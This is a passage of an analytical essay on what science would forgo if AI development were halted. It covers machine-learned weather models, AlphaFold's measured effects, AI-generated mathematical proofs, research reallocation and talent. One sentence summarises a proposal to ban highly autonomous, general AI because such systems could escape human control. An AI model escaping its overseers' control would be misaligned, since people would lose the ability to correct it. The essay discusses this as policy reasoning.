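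In December 2025, NOAA began daily use of a global weather model built with machine learning. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the model needs up to 99.7% less computing than its conventional counterpart. At the historical growth rate of NOAA's computing capacity, matching a saving that large with new computers would take about 14 years. A related system, which produces a range of possible forecasts, gives useful predictions 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the conventional version.

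The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based model against which others are usually compared. Since 2025 it has also run its own machine-learned system, AIFS, alongside that model. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5% to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables. An upgrade in May 2026 added forecasts of waves and snow cover, which also beat the physics model's, according to ECMWF (2026).

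An independent test was less favourable to AIFS. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared both models' surface wind forecasts with measurements from more than 9,000 weather stations between July and November 2025. AIFS runs ten times faster on about a thousandth of the energy, but the physics model was substantially better at every forecast length. Statistically correcting both sets of forecasts removed much of the gap, except in the first few days. AIFS may have done worse partly because it works on a grid of about 30 km, against 9 km for the physics model, and so can't represent local terrain as well. ECMWF still considers the physics model indispensable for fine detail.

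AI has also had mixed results in hurricane forecasting. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that a Google DeepMind model predicted storm tracks 12 to 72 hours ahead slightly better than the center's official forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season. The main American physics model was among the least accurate. Up to early September 2026, DeepMind's model was again more accurate on tracks than all other public forecast guidance, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes a paper in Nature which found that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier two-day ones. But AIFS, another AI model that did well on tracks in 2025, had essentially no skill at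 predicting hurricane strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

AI weather models such as ECMWF's AIFS would probably survive most versions of a halt, because running them is inference and takes little computing. However, they still depend on decades of supercomputer work. ECMWF trains AIFS on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022 and on its own more recent analyses, and it needs a physics model to produce both. A freeze would leave that archive intact, but finer detail in future training data would have to come from the existing supercomputers. Because these models are a form of AI, a broad ban on research into training methods could also slow their improvement.

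### Productivity and the slowing of Moore's law

Computers have also contributed to economic growth outside research. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology accounts for more than a third of American productivity growth since 1974. In earlier studies, it accounts for nearly all the improvement in total factor productivity in the late 1990s. In data from the Conference Board, a business research group, computing and communications equipment has a much smaller share of the economy than ordinary capital, but its services grew 7.5 times as fast, so the two contributed almost equally to growth.

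These shares can't be combined with Jones's breakdown of American growth, which has no separate category for computers and counts the research that improved chips under ideas. A freeze would not necessarily remove the full third of productivity growth attributed to computers, because firms could keep finding new uses for the ones they have. They would, however, lose the gains from faster and cheaper computers.

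The slowing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, is a partial natural experiment. Early this century, researchers began to warn that chips were reaching physical limits. If science depends heavily on faster chips, progress should have slowed in the fields that rely on them most.

Weather forecasting shows no obvious sign of this. ECMWF's physics model had its largest improvement in over a decade in 2025, after an upgrade to the forecasting system. But the slowdown is a poor guide to the effects of a freeze, because computing kept growing. NOAA's computing power grew at an almost perfectly steady exponential rate up to 2017. Users bought bigger machines, and chip designers turned to processors that do many calculations at once. In the game of Go, where programmers adopted such chips, the cost of computing fell much faster than Moore's law would predict.

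The clearer danger is cost. In computer chess, the computing power a dollar could buy grew by about 48% a year. At that rate, a weather service could get a machine ten times as powerful for the same money by waiting six years. If prices stopped falling, a service with a $50 million computer would have to pay $500 million for one that made its forecasts a third of a degree more accurate, and $5 billion for the next third. Few governments would pay this, so progress from bigger machines could largely stop even without a legal limit.

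Thompson doubts that other kinds of innovation can make up for the loss, and told MIT News that in many applications the gains from Moore's law were too large to replace. Machine learning has since improved weather forecasting, one of the five fields he studied, by as much as many years of hardware progress would have. But few other fields have such a long and consistent archive of data to learn from.

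### Which sciences would feel a freeze

Fields that rely on large simulations would lose the most from a halt. Besides weather forecasting, these include climate science, seismic imaging and much of astrophysics. Weather modellers would like grid boxes 1 km wide, which would let them represent mountain ranges properly. That would take about 2,000 times as much computing, or 18 years of growth at NOAA's historical pace.

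Thompson and colleagues think many other sciences depend on computing in the same way, because they too need finer approximations, deeper searches or repeated runs. They cite the research firm Hyperion, which collected 690 examples of high-performance computing and found that investing in it increased scientific innovation. But a collection of examples is weak evidence about the average project, and the main study covered fields where computing was already known to matter.

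In genetics, particle physics and large astronomical surveys, instruments produce ever more data, so a fixed amount of computing would cover a shrinking share of it. Better algorithms could help a good deal, since they save the most computation on large inputs. Scientists could also discard more data at the source, at the risk of losing something important.

A halt would affect most laboratory and field sciences much less than fields that rely on heavy computation. A cancer trial takes years because doctors have to follow patients, and a plant breeder has to wait for the next harvest. Chemists and cell biologists use computers constantly, but an ordinary desktop can handle much of their analysis, and experiments take up most of their time. Some would lose indirectly, for example if better simulations could have helped them decide which experiments to skip. Proofs and hand calculations need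 even less computing, though many theorists now test their ideas in simulations.

A field's dependence on computing also changes as its methods change. Protein science was mainly laboratory work until computer prediction became good enough to replace some experiments. A halt could prevent a similar change in other laboratory sciences, and records of past progress would not show that loss.

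## What science would forgo if AI stayed at its present level

AI could speed up science further if scientists made more use of existing models or if developers built more capable ones. Most proposed halts would let existing models run, so science would forgo only the second gain. The first could still be large, because a research tool can take years to show its full effect. Economists are still working out what changed after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021.

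### AlphaFold and the study of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, biologists have determined the shapes of about 130,000 different proteins this way. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. DeepMind put the first 365,000 predictions online in July 2021 and had covered more than 200 million proteins a year later. These predictions would remain available under a halt because they are files in a free database.

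Three pairs of researchers have measured AlphaFold's effect in different ways. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who build on AlphaFold with other structural biologists, who study protein shapes. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined structural biology's total output and whether other biologists turned to proteins whose shapes had been unknown. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins AlphaFold predicts with confidence to those it predicts poorly.

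| Study | Structures found by experiment | Less explored proteins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | AlphaFold users submit 45–49% more | Users' structures are more unusual |
| Hill and Stein | Total almost unchanged | Other basic research on previously unsolved proteins up 16–25% relative to solved ones |
| Mohnen and Gans | Up 41% for proteins that AlphaFold predicts well along their whole length | No rise in first structures, fewer new folds |

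The figures in the middle column conflict less than they appear to. If AlphaFold had made its users 45% more productive, the total should have risen noticeably, unless everyone else slowed down. Many of its users would probably have produced more anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the first study, discloses that DeepMind supported the study. The 41% in the last row compares one group of proteins with another, so laboratories could have produced it by switching from badly predicted proteins to well predicted ones.

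The conflict over novelty is harder to explain away. Mohnen and Gans find that follow-up work on proteins with a known structure rose by 64%, and that when laboratories solved a protein's structure for the first time, it was more often a close relative of one already solved. They point out that today's experiments supply the training data for later models, so a tool that draws researchers towards familiar proteins could leave those models with data that covers less of biology.

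AlphaFold has changed how researchers determine protein shapes by experiment. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and reconstruct the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. The easiest way to do this is to start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before 2021, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no relative of known shape than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points, and more than half of the shortcut reconstructions for proteins with no such relative started from an AlphaFold prediction.

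Researchers keep doing experiments partly because AlphaFold's predictions have limits. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, while drug designers want to know the shape it takes with a drug attached.

AlphaFold has also benefited the rest of biology. In a sample of about 547,000 proteins, research on those with previously unsolved structures had risen 35% to 40% by 2024 relative to research on those with solved structures. In one case, AlphaFold revealed the shape of Tmem81, a protein with no previously known role in reproduction, which helped a team work out how sperm and egg cells recognise each other in zebrafish. But the increase started from a low base, since solved proteins had attracted at least nine times as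 many papers each, and some of the relative gain may reflect a shift in attention away from solved proteins.

Hill and Stein found no matching rise in early drug research, though their measure is noisy and companies don't publish much of this work. A likely reason is that companies cannot tell from a protein's shape alone whether the protein is involved in a disease. Biologists have to establish that in cells and animals first. The gains from a model released in 2021 may therefore still reach medicine, and a halt would not prevent that.

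### Hundreds of proofs at once

AI has moved faster in mathematics, which doesn't depend on slow physical experiments. The early claims were unreliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. A few months later, in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith quoted a count of about 100 Erdős problems that AI tools had helped settle since that October. Most of the help was still literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

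The results became harder to dismiss in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946. In September, the company claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the work took 88 hours, plus 17 for formal checking. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies.

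On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the largest claims, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

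It is still unclear how much of this is true. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It told reporters that its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum for the share with problems because much of the rest has had no independent review.

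Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that have no Lean version. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, because nobody can judge how selective the release was without them. Michael Douglas of Harvard speaks of a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI rubbish, and one specialist could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

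Expert readers' time is now scarcer than proofs. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, OpenAI conceded that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A stronger model could worsen the shortage by producing more proofs, or ease it by writing more of the Lean checks and explaining its work better. A halt would prevent both. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves models trained before the signing in service, so the existing model could go on producing proofs if OpenAI released it or kept running it.

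### Results that need a laboratory

Evidence from experimental work is more limited. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo, so that the model could propose experiments, receive the results and choose the next round. The cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. Noahpinion quotes a commentator who says the system tests 6,000 combinations per round, compared with 20 or 30 in a good month for a human researcher. This kind of search suits AI well because each test is small and quick and a robot can score it, none of which is true of a study of ageing in mice.

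In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the model may still have contributed something, but the case is weak evidence that it can make discoveries by itself.

The best-designed test was a randomized trial of beginners, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a wet laboratory, where people handle cells and liquids by hand. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not significant. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used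 models from mid-2025, and it provides little evidence about experienced scientists, who already have the practical skills. It does suggest that good written advice was not enough to make up for the novices' lack of those skills.

### More papers, narrower topics

Gains for individual scientists don't necessarily add up to gains for science. In a study published in Nature in January 2026, Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. Across science, however, AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5% narrower. AI works best where data is plentiful, so it may be drawing scientists towards questions that already have a lot of data. The threefold gap certainly overstates how much AI raises a given scientist's output, because ambitious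 scientists with large teams are probably quicker to adopt it. In the AlphaFold study that matched researchers on their past records, users published only 2.5% more.

In *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's overall effect on science could be negative. They note that the yearly number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed level or slowed. One explanation is that scientists can read only so much, so when papers multiply, they fall back on well-known work and are less likely to notice unfamiliar ideas. Careers also depend on publishing often, which further discourages risky projects. AI would make both problems worse by making papers easier to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

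They also make arguments that would hold even if overproduction were not the cause. Scientists tend to be poor programmers and misuse AI in ways that are hard to spot. Even before generative AI, machine-learning errors had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no clinically useful tool. AI may also help scientists to predict well from bad theories. Astronomers once predicted the movements of the planets accurately with the Earth at the centre, by adding small circles to the orbits whenever the predictions were wrong. They could never have learned from more accurate predictions that the Earth goes round the Sun. In a modern parallel, a model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity.

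AI could also solve problems without adding to human understanding, which science needs to train newcomers and develop new theories. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the mathematician William Thurston proved several of the most important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, in papers that others found hard to follow. Graduate students then stopped studying foliations, although interesting questions remained.

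The argument about attention fits the reaction to OpenAI's manuscripts. But Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for a slowdown is weak, as they partly concede. One of their measures, based on citation patterns, doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. A reader also objected that AI leaders who promise a century of progress in a decade have future systems in mind, while the essay describes models like those of July 2025. A system that could find errors or propose better theories might ease the problems they describe.

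Nearly all of these harms come from AI that scientists already have and would keep under a halt. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the harms should worry people who hope to get most of the benefits by spreading existing AI as much as people who want stronger models. The remedies Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as rewarding scientists for something other than the number of papers, need no new AI.

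### What stronger AI might add

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He imagines millions of copies of a system that does a biologist's whole job, from choosing the question to directing the experiments. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as new ways to measure or edit cells, and that more talent could produce them much faster.

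In the growth model's earlier example, where knowledge grows by 0.82% a year, producing a century of growth in ten years would take about 43 times today's research input, sustained for the whole decade. Ten times the input would not be enough, because ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Millions of AI researchers could perhaps supply 43 times the thinking. But unless they could also supply far more experiments, total research input would rise much less, for the same reason that people can't fully replace computers.

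Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy differ by more than a factor of twenty. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that widespread use could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16% over a decade. The two measures aren't quite the same, but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can take over and how much money it saves on each. Both forecasts mainly describe firms adopting AI of roughly the kind that already existed, so a halt would preserve much of the gain, and neither figure measures what would be lost. Acemoglu also leaves out large scientific breakthroughs, which he thought unlikely within ten years.

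Medicine is the clearest example of how slow steps limit the gains from faster ones. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years. Biologists first show that a protein matters in a disease, then chemists look for a molecule that acts on it, and researchers test that molecule in animals and finally in people. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, seven of them in human trials and review. If AI made everything before the trials ten times faster, the first five years would shrink to six months, but the drug would still take seven and a half years. Development would be only 1.6 times as fast. Hill and Stein likewise call clinical trials a formidable bottleneck and doubt that even vast improvements in earlier steps would guarantee large gains in health soon.

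This calculation covers only delay, and the number of new drugs could rise by more. Companies can test many candidates at once, and better candidates fail less often. If one in ten now passes its trials and AI raised that to one in five, the same trials would yield twice as many drugs. Amodei adds that trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than nothing, and detecting so small an effect takes many patients. The history of HIV partly supports him. The first drug to block a key viral enzyme had a dramatic effect, and American regulators, who were in a hurry, approved it in 1995, six years after researchers published the enzyme's structure.

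But regulators did that without AI. Governments could also speed up trials and approvals under a halt, and would then get more from the discoveries that existing models have made possible. Some waiting would remain in any case, because researchers cannot establish a treatment's twenty-year safety from two years of data.

The loss from a halt would vary a good deal by field. It would be largest and come soonest in mathematics, theoretical physics and software, where an AI can do most of the work and often check it. In medicine, much of the loss would come only after ten years or more. In fields with good archives of data, narrow models can achieve a lot without general intelligence, as machine-learned weather forecasts show.

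### Would Tool AI be enough?

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that humanity can have most of the benefits of AI without the most dangerous kind. It proposes prohibiting systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, because they could replace people and escape their control. Systems with only one or two of these properties would stay legal, with stricter rules for more powerful ones. AlphaFold, which is very capable but narrow, is an example of a system that would stay legal.

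*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's promise if AI stays at its present level. Aguirre reasons that people have barely started to use current systems, and that many of the best scientific models are narrow and need modest computing. He adds that physics and medicine already have millions of human experts, who need better tools more than they need replacements. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He accepts the delay because the benefits of more powerful AI would still be available once people could build it safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent.

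Aguirre's claim is easy to misapply to a halt, because he does not propose freezing AI at its present level. He wants companies to keep developing tools, including fairly general ones that stay under human control. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It encourages narrow scientific AI, but its limits on training would deprive science of some of the tools Aguirre counts on.

The best reply to Aguirre is that tools don't add researchers, who are probably the scarcest input in most of science. If a tool doubled what every scientist gets done, knowledge in the growth example would be 6.8% higher after ten years than without the tool, which would put science about eight years ahead. The lead would keep growing but never exceed 28 years. For science to stay on a faster path, research input has to keep rising, and AI that could do research by itself might allow that for as long as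 people could build more computers to run it. OpenAI's mathematical results also count against the idea that narrow systems are enough, since a general model produced them, most of them by one fixed procedure.

Aguirre could answer that tools keep improving too, and that autonomous researchers would soon be waiting for the same experiments and trials as human ones. This answer is convincing for medicine over the next decade or so, but not for mathematics. Over several decades it weakens in every field, because more capable AI could also design faster experiments and build the laboratories to run them. His case for waiting then depends on the benefits still being available after the wait, which is true for humanity as a whole but not for patients who die before a cure is found.

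## Moving researchers and money from AI into other fields

A halt would free money and a small number of people that other sciences could use. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff at the top AI companies at about 5,000. That is around 0.05% of the world's researchers, based on Jones's figure of just under 10 million. Research employment has been growing by about 3% a year, so the world already adds 5,000 researchers roughly every week.

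Chip designers would add more. Nvidia alone reported about 27,000 research and development employees in early 2025, though some of them could still design other chips under a ban on better AI chips. If a broad halt released 100,000 people, a guess that includes staff at smaller AI companies, they would equal only 1% of the world's researchers. Many of them already count as researchers, so a chip designer who moved into battery chemistry would add to battery research without raising the world's total.

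The staff of the top companies are unusually able, so each could do more than an ordinary scientist. But even if each of the 5,000 did the work of ten, they would add only 0.5% to research outside AI.

Some AI researchers would be returning to universities. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with about 20% in 2004. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that after AI professors left a university, fewer of its graduates founded AI companies. These studies are good evidence that a halt could bring researchers back to computer science departments, but because they cover only computer science, they don't show that AI has drawn researchers away from chemistry or biology. Not everyone would return, because banks and software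 companies also pay well for people who can program and do statistics.

### Why the money may stay away

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies planned to spend that amount on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. This is about a quarter of the roughly $3 trillion the world spends each year on research and development. If a scientist costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and support, a tenth of the $725 billion would pay for 290,000 scientists for a year, nearly 3% of the present number.

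Most of the money spent on AI would probably not go to research in other fields. Some of the spending would continue under a halt, because companies would still need data centres to run finished models. The rest is private capital, which companies are investing because they expect to sell AI services. If that prospect disappeared, they could pay off debts, buy back shares or pay dividends. Their shareholders would then look for the next best return, perhaps in housing or oil. Lenders that had planned to finance AI companies would lend to other borrowers.

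Some of the money would go to drug companies and other firms that do research, but little would go to basic science. As the economist Kyle Myers explains in a 2019 article, companies have less reason than society to pay for a scientific discovery because they find it hard to capture its full value. This is why governments fund most basic research, and they would have to decide to fund more of it. They could tax the companies to do so, but a halt would shrink the profits available to tax.

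Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million of public funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, led to 2.3 more patents in industry, according to Myers's (2024) lecture slides in *The Economics of Science*. At that rate, $10 billion would lead to 2,300 more, although the rate would probably fall if the money arrived faster than laboratories could hire.

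Other sciences would also benefit even without extra funding. Universities that can't match AI salaries could hire programmers more easily. Electricity and chips would be cheaper for everyone else, and some chips bought for AI training could run scientific simulations instead, where inspectors allowed it and programmers adapted the code.

### What it costs to change subject

A scientist who moves to a new topic gives up years of accumulated knowledge. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much extra money scientists want before they will move further from what they know. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to enter these competitions depended on the money on offer and on the topic's similarity to their earlier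 publications.

Researchers want a lot of money to change what they study. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's work requires roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than any common NIH grant provides. An earlier version of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that it takes an extra $1 million a year to produce a change of one standard deviation, which Myers calls qualitatively small. Over a four-year grant, that would also come to $4 million. Familiarity with the topic matters much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the published paper, reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

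The grants' effects also faded after four to five years. Myers measured these effects by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Those who won grants published more than those who didn't, and their papers moved towards the topic the NIH had requested.

At $4 million each, moving 5,000 people would cost $20 billion, less than 3% of the four companies' planned spending. Moving 500,000 would cost $2 trillion. The money would go out as research grants, so it would pay for science as well as for persuading people to move. Myers finds that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset their extra cost.

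His estimates are only a rough guide to a halt. The scientists he studied could refuse to switch and carry on with their old work, but AI researchers whose work had become illegal could not, so they might need less persuading. However, they would probably have more to learn than a cancer biologist who takes up a different tumour, and learning a laboratory science takes years however large the grant. The smallest change would be to move into narrow AI for science, such as weather or protein models, which the draft by Scher and colleagues encourages. There they could use most of their existing skills, but they would depend on other scientists for data and experiments.

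Myers knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Governments that wanted to use a halt to strengthen other fields would probably need to create such grants.

### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

A sudden influx of talent can also push out people already in a field. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied what happened after 1992, when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. About 336 of them settled in the United States, where some 29,000 mathematicians had been active. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician.

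The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America after the Soviet Union collapsed is a good natural experiment because Soviet mathematics had developed in isolation and had different strengths. In the late 1980s there were 1.4 Soviet papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Some Americans therefore had to compete with world experts, while others faced little new competition. Borjas and Doran used each group's output up to 1991 to predict how much its members would publish between 1992 and 1999, allowing for age, and compared this with what they actually published.

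| Group | Papers expected per year | Papers published per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Americans whose work was closest to Soviet mathematics (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans whose work was furthest from it (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

American mathematics had gained some of the best mathematicians in the world, but its total output did not measurably change. A longer comparison, up to 2008, shows 284 more papers a year than expected, a difference that could also be due to chance.

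A shortage of posts explains much of this. American departments that train PhD students employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 in 1994–95. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs in 1991–92, and unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12%. Many Americans who competed with the émigrés moved to weaker universities, where they taught more and had fewer colleagues to work with. Others left research, some for Wall Street.

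Counting papers probably makes the result look worse than it was. Journals have limited space, so better papers displace weaker ones without raising the count. Citations were about 4% higher than expected, although this too could be chance. The visitors also brought methods that Americans had never learned. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before a Soviet mathematician helped him.

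The effects on students were also mixed. Students with a Soviet adviser went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3% of students had one, and students whose American advisers competed with the émigrés did worse. Borjas and Doran's rough calculation gives a small net loss.

If AI researchers entered biology without new posts, they could similarly displace people already in the field. The shortage might be more severe than it was in mathematics, because biologists need benches, reagents and time on shared microscopes, while mathematicians need little more than a desk and a library. The AI researchers would also start as beginners, whereas the Soviet mathematicians were already leaders in their subjects. A government could avoid much of the displacement by paying for new posts and equipment at the same time, which the United States did little of for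 mathematics in the 1990s.

New posts would not remove all of the competition, however, because researchers also compete for readers' attention. Borjas and Doran also compared countries and found larger losses in those whose mathematicians published in internationally competitive journals and in those that took in more émigrés.

Some established scientists would respond by changing topic themselves. In a later study, *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received many émigrés. Each additional person in a field found less left to do, and these diminishing returns outweighed the spillovers that would have drawn people toward the newcomers. If thousands of programmers crowded into protein design during a halt, the same reaction would spread talent more evenly, but the scientists who left would bear the switching costs that Myers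 measured.

### What 5% more researchers would add

The growth model gives an idea of what reallocation could achieve if posts and equipment were available. For example, in an economy where knowledge grows by 1% a year, λ is 1 (no duplicated effort) and β is 3 (the rate at which ideas get harder to find), research input must be growing by 3% a year. In this example, reallocation raises the number of researchers to 5% above its old path and keeps it there.

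Growth in knowledge rises at once from 1% to 1.05% a year, then drifts back towards 1% as the extra researchers use up the easier ideas. By Jones's half-life formula, half of the increase is gone after 22 years. The stock of ideas ends up higher by a factor of 1.05^(1/3), or about 1.6%. The gain reaches 0.4% after ten years and 1.0% after thirty.

At 1% growth a year, a permanent gain of 1.6% puts science about 20 months ahead of where it would have been. The same calculation for other numbers, with 10 million researchers to start from, gives:

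| Researchers added | Increase | Eventual gain in knowledge | Lead at 1% growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.05% | 0.02% | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.3% | 4 months |
| 500,000 | 5% | 1.6% | 20 months |

Duplicated effort would reduce these gains. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, 5% more researchers raise growth to only 1.04% and eventually raise knowledge by 1.2%. Newcomers would duplicate more work if they all chose the same few fashionable topics.

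Small changes in growth are worth a lot of money, though. The economist Matt Clancy considers a single year in which American income per person grows by 2.1% instead of 2%. The extra 0.1% is $90 for each of 340 million Americans, or $30.6 billion in the first year, and later progress builds on the higher level. In the example with 500,000 researchers, growth rises by half as much, which would be worth about $15 billion to the United States in the first year if incomes rose in step with knowledge. At $250,000 each, the researchers would cost $125 billion a year. After ten years, knowledge would be 0.4% higher and the United States alone would be gaining about $130 billion a year. Other countries would benefit from the same ideas.

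This is a reasonable case for employing more researchers, but it is just as good without a halt, because a country that can find $125 billion for science can spend it without stopping AI development. A halt makes such a programme easier only to the extent that it frees suitable people or leads governments to fund it.

### People who never become researchers

A far larger reserve consists of people with a talent for research who never get the chance to use it. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of the loss from wasted talent, covering the whole American economy. It starts from the fact that 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men in 1960, compared with 62% in 2010. The distribution of talent for medicine and law presumably didn't change in those fifty years, so many women and Black Americans must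 have been doing work that suited them less well, either because employers discriminated or because schools and families had steered them elsewhere.

Hsieh and colleagues inferred the size of these barriers from each group's occupations and wages, then calculated what output would have been if the barriers had not fallen. Their estimate is the source of the 0.3 percentage points a year in Jones's breakdown of American growth, which over fifty years makes output per worker about 16% higher. Most of the gain came from workers outside research, so the estimate shows how much barriers can reduce output, but it is little help in predicting how many more discoveries there would be without them.

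In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records and found that children of parents in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Ability explains only part of the gap. Jones reports that contact with inventors during childhood has a large influence on who becomes one, and that girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods have less of this contact than other children with the same mathematics scores. Bell and colleagues call the missing inventors "lost Einsteins" and estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families.

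The fourfold figure is best read as an upper limit. It holds only if the whole difference between groups comes from lost opportunities and the economy has room for all the additional inventors. Some of the missing inventors presumably became good doctors or teachers instead, and society would lose that work if they changed careers.

Jones also cites a 2021 estimate by Jean-Felix Brouillette that removing just the barriers that keep women from becoming inventors could raise American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century. Women were less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016.

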